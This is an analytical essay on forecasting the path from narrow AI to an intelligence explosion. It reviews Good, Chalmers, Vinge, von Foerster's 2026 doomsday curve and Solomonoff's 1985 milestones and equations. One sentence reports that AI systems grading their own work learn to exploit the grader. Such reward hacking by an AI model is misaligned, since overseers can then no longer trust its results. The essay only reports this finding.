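# Forecasting the stages from narrow AI to an intelligence explosion

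## The stages and what it means to forecast them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, especially AI, advances so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Most writers who expect one think it will come from AI that builds better AI. People have predicted dates for it since the 1960s, but some meant the first machine as intelligent as a person, while others meant the much later point at which machines far surpass people.

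Laid out in full, the path has six stages:

1. Narrow AI performs one task or a limited family of tasks, as a chess program does.
2. General AI matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks.
3. Automated AI research begins when AI does most or all of the work of building better AI.
4. A pseudo-singularity is a period of AI-driven change that looks like a singularity, although AI progress does not sustain its own acceleration across all fields.
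5. An intelligence explosion is accelerating growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.
6. A true singularity is an intelligence explosion that carries AI far beyond human ability in every field.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It might come about through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then helps to build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts both a program editing its own files and an AI building an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement.

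The stages need not come in this order. An AI could take over AI research while still falling short of people at much else, and a pseudo-singularity could be the last stage or never happen. Authors also merge stages. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) places the singularity at the moment when a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, quickly passing human intelligence by orders of magnitude. This combines at least three stages into one moment. *Tech company singularities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "AI singularity" to mean only the step from narrow AI to general AI, which doesn't require an explosion. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that accounts disagreed about the singularity's causes, its timescale, and whether it was an event or a period. Two people who both forecast "the singularity" for 2045 may therefore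 be forecasting different things.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not continue in its familiar form. The remark includes no date and no mention of intelligent machines, and Ulam does not make clear which of the two men put it that way. Eden describes it as a forecast by von Neumann, but this overstates the remark, because Ulam wrote only that progress "gives the appearance" of heading there.

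The intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument from there is short:

1. People can build such an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
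4. Those machines can design better ones again, and the process continues.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, Good only implied that the process would continue, and most of the later argument has been about that claim.

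In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as three premises so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. The premises are that there will be human-level AI, that it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will soon lead to AI as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse. The last step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

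If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. Chalmers also considers a case of diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to about 21% in total, however many generations follow. Both sequences start with the same 10% gain, so an observer who saw only that gain could not tell whether intelligence would explode or soon level off.

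Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. His main example is that a small gap in design ability, between Alan Turing and an average person, meant the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose reply appears in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, objects that such evidence suggests only that proportionality holds at some points, while the singularity hypothesis needs it to hold throughout. Chalmers had already narrowed the requirement somewhat, since the thesis need only hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Even so, one comparison between humans is weak evidence about machines forty generations later. Thorstad's objection does not show that returns will diminish, but it does mean that Good's argument, as it stands, supports the possibility of an explosion far better than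 a prediction of one.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings that authors had given to "technological singularity". They range from technology that speeds up its own development to a crisis of growing complexity, and include the inflection point at which progress starts to slow. Sandberg finds three major groupings among them: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. What anyone can forecast depends on which of the three is meant.

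On the accelerating-change view, technology improves along a smooth curve that is exponential or faster, because each advance provides tools for the next. If that is right, a careful forecaster can say roughly when AI will cross a given threshold, mostly by measuring the curve and extending it. Ray Kurzweil's predictions of specific dates rest on this view.

A prediction horizon is the point beyond which a forecaster's present knowledge no longer supports useful forecasts. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge placed one at the arrival of greater-than-human minds. A forecaster who accepts this might still predict when such minds will arrive, but cannot usefully predict what life will be like afterward. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes an older and different reason to expect prediction to fail at a singular point, which it traces to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell.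 He wrote of a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible push decides which valley it falls into. The obstacle in Maxwell's case is sensitivity to small causes, which a more intelligent forecaster would also face.

The intelligence-explosion view predicts that if AI starts to improve AI and the gains hold up, capability will rise quickly and end far above the human level. This conditional forecast covers speed and direction but leaves the starting date open. The view also gives a reason to distrust trend lines drawn from the years when people did all the research.

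The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that these views support one another in their mild forms and contradict one another in their strong forms. Someone who extends today's computing trends to make predictions about 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is denying both that the future beyond that point is unpredictable and that progress will speed up once machines do the thinking. His argument seems right, and it matters because popular accounts often take a precise date from accelerating change and the idea that what follows is unknowable from the prediction horizon. A forecaster can combine the views consistently by trusting trends only up to a certain stage, but must then specify that stage.

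### Weak, strong and pseudo-singularities

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), the economist Ihor Kendiukhov distinguished two events that people often call by the same name, "singularity". Machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence in a weak singularity and approaches infinity within a finite time in a strong one.

Kendiukhov's illustration starts with AI at level 1 and humans at level 100, using processor performance as a crude stand-in for intelligence. While humans do the engineering, AI doubles every 18 months, so it passes them after just under 10 years. AI then replaces the human engineers, its growth rate rises with its own level, and the curve goes to infinity about 2.2 years later. Getting the human level wrong by a factor of ten moves the result by only about five years.

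The interval between the two events is much less certain, because it depends on how strongly the speed of AI research responds to the intelligence of the researchers, whether human or AI. If the response is weak enough (logarithmic, in Kendiukhov's example), AI still overtakes humans and its intelligence still grows enormously, but it never becomes infinite. We cannot tell from growth so far which case applies, because every version of the model fits the same data while humans are the engineers. Kendiukhov suggests that a forecaster's best hope is for the change to begin gradually, so that growth rises above its exponential trend before AI reaches the human level.

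No physical system becomes infinitely intelligent, and Kendiukhov does not claim otherwise. Sandberg says that few people, if any, believe progress will literally become infinite, and that the infinity in such models is best read as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, after which the equations stop applying. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* adds that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. A true singularity therefore requires less than the strong version but much more than the weak one, because AI could surpass humans without leaving them far behind in every field.

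"Pseudo-singularity" has no settled definition, so the list of stages uses a working one, but the experience it describes is familiar. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly wrote that people seemed to be going through "a singularity-like event with computers, and the world wide web". He thought the singularity was a poor explanation for this, and an illusion that would always appear to be about to happen. If he is right, feeling that a singularity is starting is weak evidence that one has begun, since people would feel the same during a pseudo-singularity.

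AI-driven change could be very rapid and still fall short of a true singularity if the gains were limited to certain tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, reports that AI systems trained on their own output improve where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and do worse where it cannot. Systems that grade their own work learn to exploit the grader. Chalmers had earlier suggested that an AI's programming ability might explode without a similar gain in its ability to solve scientific or social problems, and how closely such abilities are linked is an open question. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, similarly calls intelligence multidimensional and sees much more progress on some dimensions than on others.

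Continued dependence on human input would also slow the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that AI can assist research, that better AI gives better assistance, and that the research can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. One of its examples is the AI Scientist, a system that generated ideas, ran experiments and drafted papers, but only in research environments that people had supplied. Speeding up one step may not shorten the whole research cycle if people still have to do the next step. Physical work would slow the process too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit, which will slow any feedback loop that relies on them.

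Finally, the acceleration could die out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats self-improvement like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that depends on how much each improvement raises research productivity and how much harder the next one is to make. Yudkowsky had earlier described the same threshold as the point where each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. On this account, the threshold depends on the balance between two rates rather than on a particular level of intelligence. This is a problem for forecasters because they mostly measure how capable AI is, and a very capable AI could still be below the threshold if the remaining problems were hard enough.

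### Four questions for a forecast

A forecast about any of these stages can address whether the stage will come, when it will come, how fast it will pass, and what will follow. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open.

Whether a stage will come depends partly on human choices. Chalmers claimed only that superintelligence will arrive "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation to build it, or active prevention, and he thought a lack of motivation was the most likely of these. Experts disagree even about this conditional claim. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the field as divided over whether an explosion is possible, as well as over its timing. A prediction that something will happen eventually can also never be proven wrong, so a forecast needs a deadline and an agreed test of whether the event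 has occurred.

Some forecast dates have already proved wrong. In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

The speed of the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is a separate question. Writers call this transition "takeoff", which is hard if it takes hours to months and soft if it takes years. According to an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered an intelligence explosion very likely but predicted a slow takeoff. The explainer also notes that a hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, since ordinary work by human researchers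 might produce a large enough jump.

Even confident forecasters tend to say little about what follows. Good gave odds and a deadline for the first ultraintelligent machine, but wrote of the machines that would come after it, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Kendiukhov's model likewise gives a date for the singularity but almost no description of it.

Forecasts of whether and when a stage will arrive are usually probabilities, and a single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong. If Good meant 55% by "more probable than not", he gave himself a 45% chance of being wrong. Forecasters are usually tested on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events occur. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 AI milestones an 80% chance of arriving by its deadline. If 16 arrive in time, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level.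 If only 11 do, or 55%, the forecaster is overconfident.

The test needs numerical forecasts and many resolved cases. Ulam remembered most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading up to the Second World War as amazingly correct. He also remembered that after the war von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, but none came. Without numbers, nobody can say how good a forecaster von Neumann was. The problem is worst for a true singularity, which would happen at most once. Any track record has to come from earlier stages, and skill at predicting next year's AI may not carry over to predicting what AI does after it takes over the research.

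As of December 2026, AI is well past the narrow stage and part of the way into automated AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, following an essay by the AI company Anthropic, describes a range from people writing all the code, before 2023, to agents delegating work to other agents today. At the far end, not yet reached, are agents that design and train their own successors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) responded that AI cannot yet make itself smarter. That is fair of a model working alone, but less so of a company whose coding agents help build the next model.

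## Two early forecasts: von Foerster in 1960 and Solomonoff in 1985

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, who studied feedback and control at the University of Illinois, wrote an equation for runaway growth in the world's population and calculated when it would reach infinity. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, did the same for AI research in 1985. Von Foerster's forecast doesn't involve machines, but it is one of the few singularity forecasts whose outcome we know, because its date passed in November 2026. Most of Solomonoff's forecast is still unresolved.

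### A population that reaches infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) suggested in *Doomsday* that the percentage growth rate of a human population might rise as the population gets larger. People communicate, so they can form coalitions against nature, and the growth rate will rise with their numbers if bigger coalitions work better. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they have to compete for food, and then their numbers level off.

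To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and N goes to infinity. The .87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster and his co-authors gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. Their margins of error were 5.5 years on the date, 14 billion on the numerator of 179 billion, and 0.009 on the exponent. The typical gap between the curve and the population estimates was about 7%. A margin of 5.5 years is too wide to identify a particular day, and David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking.

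Since the exponent is close to 1, the growth rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5% a year in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. The paper prints this fraction as 0.445, but its formula gives 0.503. Starting from 1960, the population would double in about 34 years, then in 17, then in 8, and would double infinitely many times before the end of November 2026.

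For the real figures, Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the third billion in 1960, the fourth in 1974, the fifth in 1987 and the sixth in 1999. The formula's values for the start of each year compare with the real population as follows:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
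| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The real population stayed slightly ahead of the curve for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. The curve overtook it soon afterward, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also finds that the formula worked only until the 1990s. By 2020 the formula's figure was more than three times too high. About 8.3 billion people were alive on November 13, 2026.

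The formula's growth rate diverged from the real one much earlier than its total did. Between 1960 and 1974, the population grew by about 2.1% a year, while the formula predicted 1.7%. Between 1974 and 1987, it grew by 1.7% a year, while the formula predicted 2.2%. The real rate had peaked around 1970 and was falling, but the formula's rate kept rising. Someone who tracked the rate could therefore have seen by the late 1980s that the theory had a serious problem, when its predicted total was still within 7% of the real one.

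### Why the fit failed

Von Foerster and his coauthors did not expect food to run out, and it did not. They argued that technology had kept pace with population for over 100 generations and would do so for at least three more, so our descendants would "not starve to death" but "be squeezed to death".

They were wrong about births because they took the growth rate to reflect the standard of living, so that a richer and better-organized population would also grow faster. Roodman describes how that link reversed over the last century or so, as women in most of the world had fewer children while material standards rose, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses it to explain why economic growth per person in the richest countries has been steady for 150 years after thousands of years in which the world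 economy accelerated. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas and produced more output. That loop became much weaker once extra output stopped leading to extra people. According to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), the United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

The curve would have failed by about now even if family size had not changed. Growth of 14% in 2020 would have required at least one birth for every seven people alive, so more than half of all women of childbearing age would have had a baby that year. Sandberg mentions a later model by the physicist Sergei Kapitza that keeps the accelerating growth but accounts for how quickly people can reproduce. That change alone keeps the predicted population from becoming infinite, and in the model population growth stops accelerating and begins to slow around 2000.

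Von Foerster may not have believed his own forecast. The paper's subtitle makes the forecast depend on growth continuing as it had over the previous two thousand years. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the population to become infinite and was writing about control. The paper gives this reading some support, since it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, which would hold the average family at just above two children. But the authors also thought such a control would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and they don't seem to have considered that family size might fall without one.

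They also took the extrapolation itself seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne, from the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the data had to be extended by only 4% of the period covered, which they thought fixed the date to within about ten years. The 4% figure is misleading because it is measured in years rather than doublings. By their formula, the population had doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, but would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 4%.

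### Later dates from the same kind of curve

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with population data up to 1998 and put the singularity at 2052, give or take 10 years. They used a more complicated curve, in which growth speeds up and slows down in waves that become shorter as the singularity approaches. To estimate this margin, they fitted the curve to eight versions of the data, adding or dropping a few points at either end. Seven versions gave similar dates. The eighth, which stopped at 1970, gave a clearly different fit, so the same method used in 1970 would not have produced the 2052 date.

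The ten years therefore measure how far the date moves when a few data points change but the formula doesn't. Changing the formula moves the date further. A simpler hyperbola fitted to the same population data gave 2078, and a second solution of the complicated formula gave 2079. The data for early centuries are also rough. Von Foerster's formula implies about 95 million people at the time of Christ, whereas Johansen and Sornette cite an estimate of 300 million.

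They knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970, and argued that this fitted their theory. They thought friction and limited size would round off the curve before it reached infinity, and took the slowdown as a sign that humanity had already entered the transition to a new regime. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, since both acceleration and slowdown now count as evidence of a coming singularity. They also made a share price forecast that was easier to check, expecting the Dow Jones index to reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021.

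Roodman switched from population to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, because he thought it a better measure of humanity's capacity to innovate. His data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He also added random shocks to the model, hoping to make infinite output possible but not inevitable. But the model still gives only a 1 in 10^69 chance that output never becomes infinite. Starting from 2019, the median date at which it does is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

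Roodman notes that the calculation allows for random events and for errors in fitting the model, but assumes that the model has the right structure. A probability like that applies to the real world only if the assumption holds. He tested it by fitting the model to the data up to a given date and checking where the next figure fell in its range of predictions. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history suggested. The four figures since 1990 were all low. In another version of the model, Roodman let economic growth use up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a collapse, so the same long acceleration is compatible with either outcome.

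Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still finds a median of 2047. He calls this an "outside view", based on the historical record alone, and contrasts it with the more usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He concludes, fairly modestly, that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. That seems to me about as much as such curves can support. Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years excluded both of the later dates, and the later margins don't account for the kind of error that made his forecast fail.

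### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI got its name, and in 1960 invented algorithmic probability, a general mathematical theory of prediction, according to Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*. His forecast, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), set out seven milestones, lettered A to G, starting with the Dartmouth meeting. He measured the wait for the second from the time of writing, and the wait for each later one from the milestones before it.

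Solomonoff called B, a general theory of problem solving, the most critical bottleneck. He thought it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. The later dates in the table are based on the 2-to-25-year range, with his "few years" between D and E taken as three.

| Milestone | Interval offered | Implied date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Dartmouth meeting | Already past | 1956 | Reached |
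| B. General theory of problem solving | 2 to 25 years from 1985 | 1987–2010 | No agreed theory |
| C. Machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B | 1992–2020 | Reached, with people still involved |
| D. Machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 5 to 10 years after B | 1992–2020 | Reached |
| E. Problem solving near the human level in chosen fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D | 1995–2023 | Reached in mathematics and programming |
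| F. Capacity near that of all computer scientists together | About 10 years after E | 2005–2033 | Not reached |
| G. Capacity many times that | About 11 years after F | 2016–2044 | Not reached |

C counts as reached because Solomonoff required only useful work on self-improvement. In 1985 the best candidate was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that did well in several areas but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several later successes, including AI that found better ways to train neural networks, designed a faster method of multiplying matrices, and helped write the code for new AI systems.

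Machines learned to read English and to solve hard mathematical problems although nobody had produced the general theory that Solomonoff expected to come first. He had allowed for a limited version of this, writing that builders might get something "superficially like" E by putting a large number of expert systems (programs that hold many facts about one field) into one very fast computer. He doubted that this approach would go far, because much human thinking is unconscious and nobody could write it down as rules.

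He was more successful in predicting the method. He thought that programming all the shades of meaning in English by hand would be too arduous, and that a machine would have to learn them from context as people do. Large language models do learn this way, though from enormous quantities of text rather than the progression from simple to harder sentences that he imagined. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) traces another of his 1985 ideas to today's models, that a machine could learn from past problems how to solve new ones quickly. For decades this idea was mostly of academic interest because nobody could put it into practice.

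Solomonoff's dates look respectable if we ignore milestone B, though for reasons other than the ones he gave. Language models that meet D arrived in the early 2020s, at the end of the implied range or just after it, and E followed within a few years, as he had predicted. But the ranges for C, D and E are each 28 years wide, and all of them start from B, which hasn't happened, so if we require B, the later dates never applied.

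### From milestone F to infinity

Later writers took up Solomonoff's explanation of what happens after F. In his account, computer scientists were doubling computing power per dollar about every four years. Once AI systems equal to the whole human community of computer scientists join them, twice as much research gets done and the doubling takes two years. The faster computers can then run more AI researchers, who shorten the next doubling further.

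*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* restates this in a simpler form that does not appear in the 1985 paper. Suppose that AI does all the research and the first doubling of computer speed takes 2 years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

By the end of the fourth year, the computers have doubled in speed infinitely many times. Each doubling in von Foerster's curve also takes about half of the remaining time.

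The tenth doubling would take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. If each doubling requires new chips, someone must design, manufacture and install them in that time. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take 3¾ years, but after that speed doubles four times a year and never becomes infinite. The computers would still be a thousand times faster after 5¼ years, so the practical difference might not be large at first.

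Solomonoff's own version keeps the human researchers and adds a budget. It has two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and starts at 1. The amount of computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the yearly spending on AI researchers. The first equation says that the community grows by as much computing power as the money buys. The second says that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community, and Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of size 1 would produce a doubling every four years. Together they give

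dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates, and c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R.

If R is 1, one year's spending at the starting price would buy AI equal to the entire human community. Solomonoff calculated that infinity would arrive after 4.62 years in that case, after 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, so the timing depends only weakly on money.

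To date his forecast, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, which he expected to come close to the capability of the whole computer science community, would cost 100 billion dollars. If prices halved every four years, the same machines would cost about 100 million dollars after forty years. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to an R of 0.1. With these numbers, the model starts in 2025 and its projected capability becomes infinite around 2036.

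AI companies now spend far more than ten million dollars a year on computers. Spending ten billion would make R equal to 100, and if the rest of his assumptions had held in 2025, the equation would have reached infinity in about six months. That didn't happen, most likely because the process it describes hasn't started. The equation applies only when AI researchers can replace human ones, and buying enough hardware doesn't by itself produce such researchers. The model's main claim is therefore still untested, but his hardware date was a poor guide to when the process would begin.

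Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally either, and predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years. He said the assumption he trusted least was that computing costs would keep falling. Past declines had depended on a succession of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he wrote that for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

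### Moravec's refinement

The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of this assumption the argument needs. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) began with a model in which each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed, and the faster computers then produce more knowledge. This model reaches infinity, as Solomonoff's does. Moravec thought it too optimistic, because new discoveries often make older ones obsolete instead of adding to them. But the model still reached infinity when he let speed grow only as the square of knowledge. When he made speed proportional to knowledge, it gave ordinary exponential growth.

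Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, considered a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to some power. Any power greater than 1 takes the quantity to infinity in a finite time, which is 1 unit for a power of 2, 10 units for 1.1, and 100 units for 1.01. A forecaster could therefore be nearly right about the power and still be wrong about the date by a factor of ten.

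*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) calculates the resulting spread for an illustrative range of values for how strongly AI progress feeds back on itself, some too weak for an explosion and some strong enough. Among the cases that do explode, half reach infinity within 17.3 months, but 15% take more than five years and 7% more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values just above the threshold take so long. Even if an explosion were known to be coming, nobody could put a useful upper limit on its date without measuring the feedback precisely.

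### The curve compared with the mechanism

The two forecasts use nearly the same mathematics. The yearly increase in population in von Foerster's equation is roughly proportional to the square of the population, and the same is true of researchers in Solomonoff's once there are many of them. Von Foerster also had a mechanism in mind, based on coalitions, but he got his constants by fitting two thousand years of data and thought the formula summarized the record adequately even if the mechanism was wrong. Solomonoff had no data on AIs that did research because none existed, so he had to assume how they would behave.

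Von Foerster's curve gave a world population figure for every year, and those figures stayed within about 12% of the truth for over three decades. The curve contained no stages, so it could not forecast their order, and it did not predict the change in family size. Solomonoff forecast the order of the stages and roughly how fast the last ones would go once they began. His starting date was little more than a guess, but a person could reject it and still accept the rest of his forecast.

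Population growth stopped accelerating because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer. AI systems that do research have no close parallel to this. Solomonoff pointed out that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive but copying it would cost very little, and a company that profits from such machines has a strong incentive to run more of them. Davidson's account of economic growth suggests that AI could restore the old loop, in which more output leads to more workers and more ideas.

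The weaker step in Solomonoff's argument is his assumption that twice as many researchers would make computing cheaper twice as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that chip improvements have required more and more labor and capital, partly because good ideas become harder to find and partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. If each doubling of speed needed twice as much research as the one before, the faster AI would only just keep up, and every doubling would take 2 years instead of less time than the last.

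## Vinge's forecast and the limits of foresight

Solomonoff's equations stop at the date when capability becomes infinite, so they don't describe what happens afterward. Vernor Vinge thought nobody could predict what would happen after greater-than-human minds arrived. He also gave a range of dates for their arrival and listed signs that would appear before it. We can now check most of the signs, and the range of dates has four years left. His claim that nobody can predict what follows needs a different kind of test, because these minds haven't arrived yet.

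### The texts of 1983 and 1993

In an interview reproduced in part in the science fiction dictionary entry *Singularity*, Vinge recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first published work on the subject. He wrote there that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that the world would then pass far beyond our understanding, but he gave no date. His evidence came mostly from science fiction writing. He thought writers could no longer set a realistic story more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war in between had held back progress.

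Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vinge (1993) presented a fuller version called *The Coming Technological Singularity*. It describes four routes to superhuman intelligence:

1. Researchers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
3. The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
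4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge was also more confident because there were several routes. If each of the four had an even chance of succeeding by 2030, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 94%. But he also wrote that every route except biology depended largely on better computer hardware. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint with notes from 2003, adds that biology depends on hardware indirectly. A long stall in hardware could therefore have blocked all four, so having several routes improves the odds less than the calculation suggests.

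Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement in hardware. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within thirty years, so Vinge named specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought this range reasonable.

Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in quality as well as speed. He explained the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

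### The window and the signs in December 2026

The 1993 essay contains two deadlines. In the abstract, Vinge wrote that we would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which ended in March 2023. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the best language models of that time as having more general knowledge than any living person, but doing little better than random guessing on hard science questions. The forecast in the abstract therefore seems to have been wrong, unless "means" includes methods that might later lead to superhuman AI. The main text gives a range that runs to the end of 2030.

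AI is not yet better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, so strong superhumanity has not arrived. Weak superhumanity is harder to rule out, since AI already does some programming and mathematics as well as a skilled person and much faster. Vinge did not specify a test that would settle the matter, and he wrote that he would be "surprised" by a date outside his window without giving a probability. If the event comes in 2029, it will fall within that window, which is 25 years wide.

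Vinge's signs are easier to check. Some come from his 1993 essay, and he added others in 1998 in replies to critics.

| Sign | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computers as powerful as a human brain | Reached, by common estimates |
| Machines taking over higher and higher levels of work | Well under way |
| Lasting unemployment caused by technology | Not on a large scale |
| Radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster | No agreed measure |
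| Biological methods replacing conventional software engineering in the most powerful systems | Reached |
| The best research groups no longer short of skilled people | Not reached |

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) puts the brain's capacity at 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. The fastest supercomputers passed the lower figure in 2008 and the higher one in 2011. The long gap between those machines and today's AI fits Vinge's expectation that the software would be tricky and would need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain.

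Vinge's most impressive sign was a turn to biological methods. In 1998, he proposed that forecasters watch how people build very large systems. If programmers kept specifying every step, he would bet against a singularity. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought a singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. Fourteen years later, in 2012, neural networks, which are loosely modeled on the brain and learn from examples, had a striking success in image recognition, and they then took over much of AI research. Developers now train their largest models and then run experiments to find out what those models can do.

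Vinge was less successful at judging the routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. So far, AI has advanced much further. He also suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. For some years such teams did beat computers playing alone, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

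Vinge also predicted that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work that further improvements required. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computing power used to train leading AI models has instead grown by a factor of about 4.5 each year since 2010, although larger budgets explain part of that growth.

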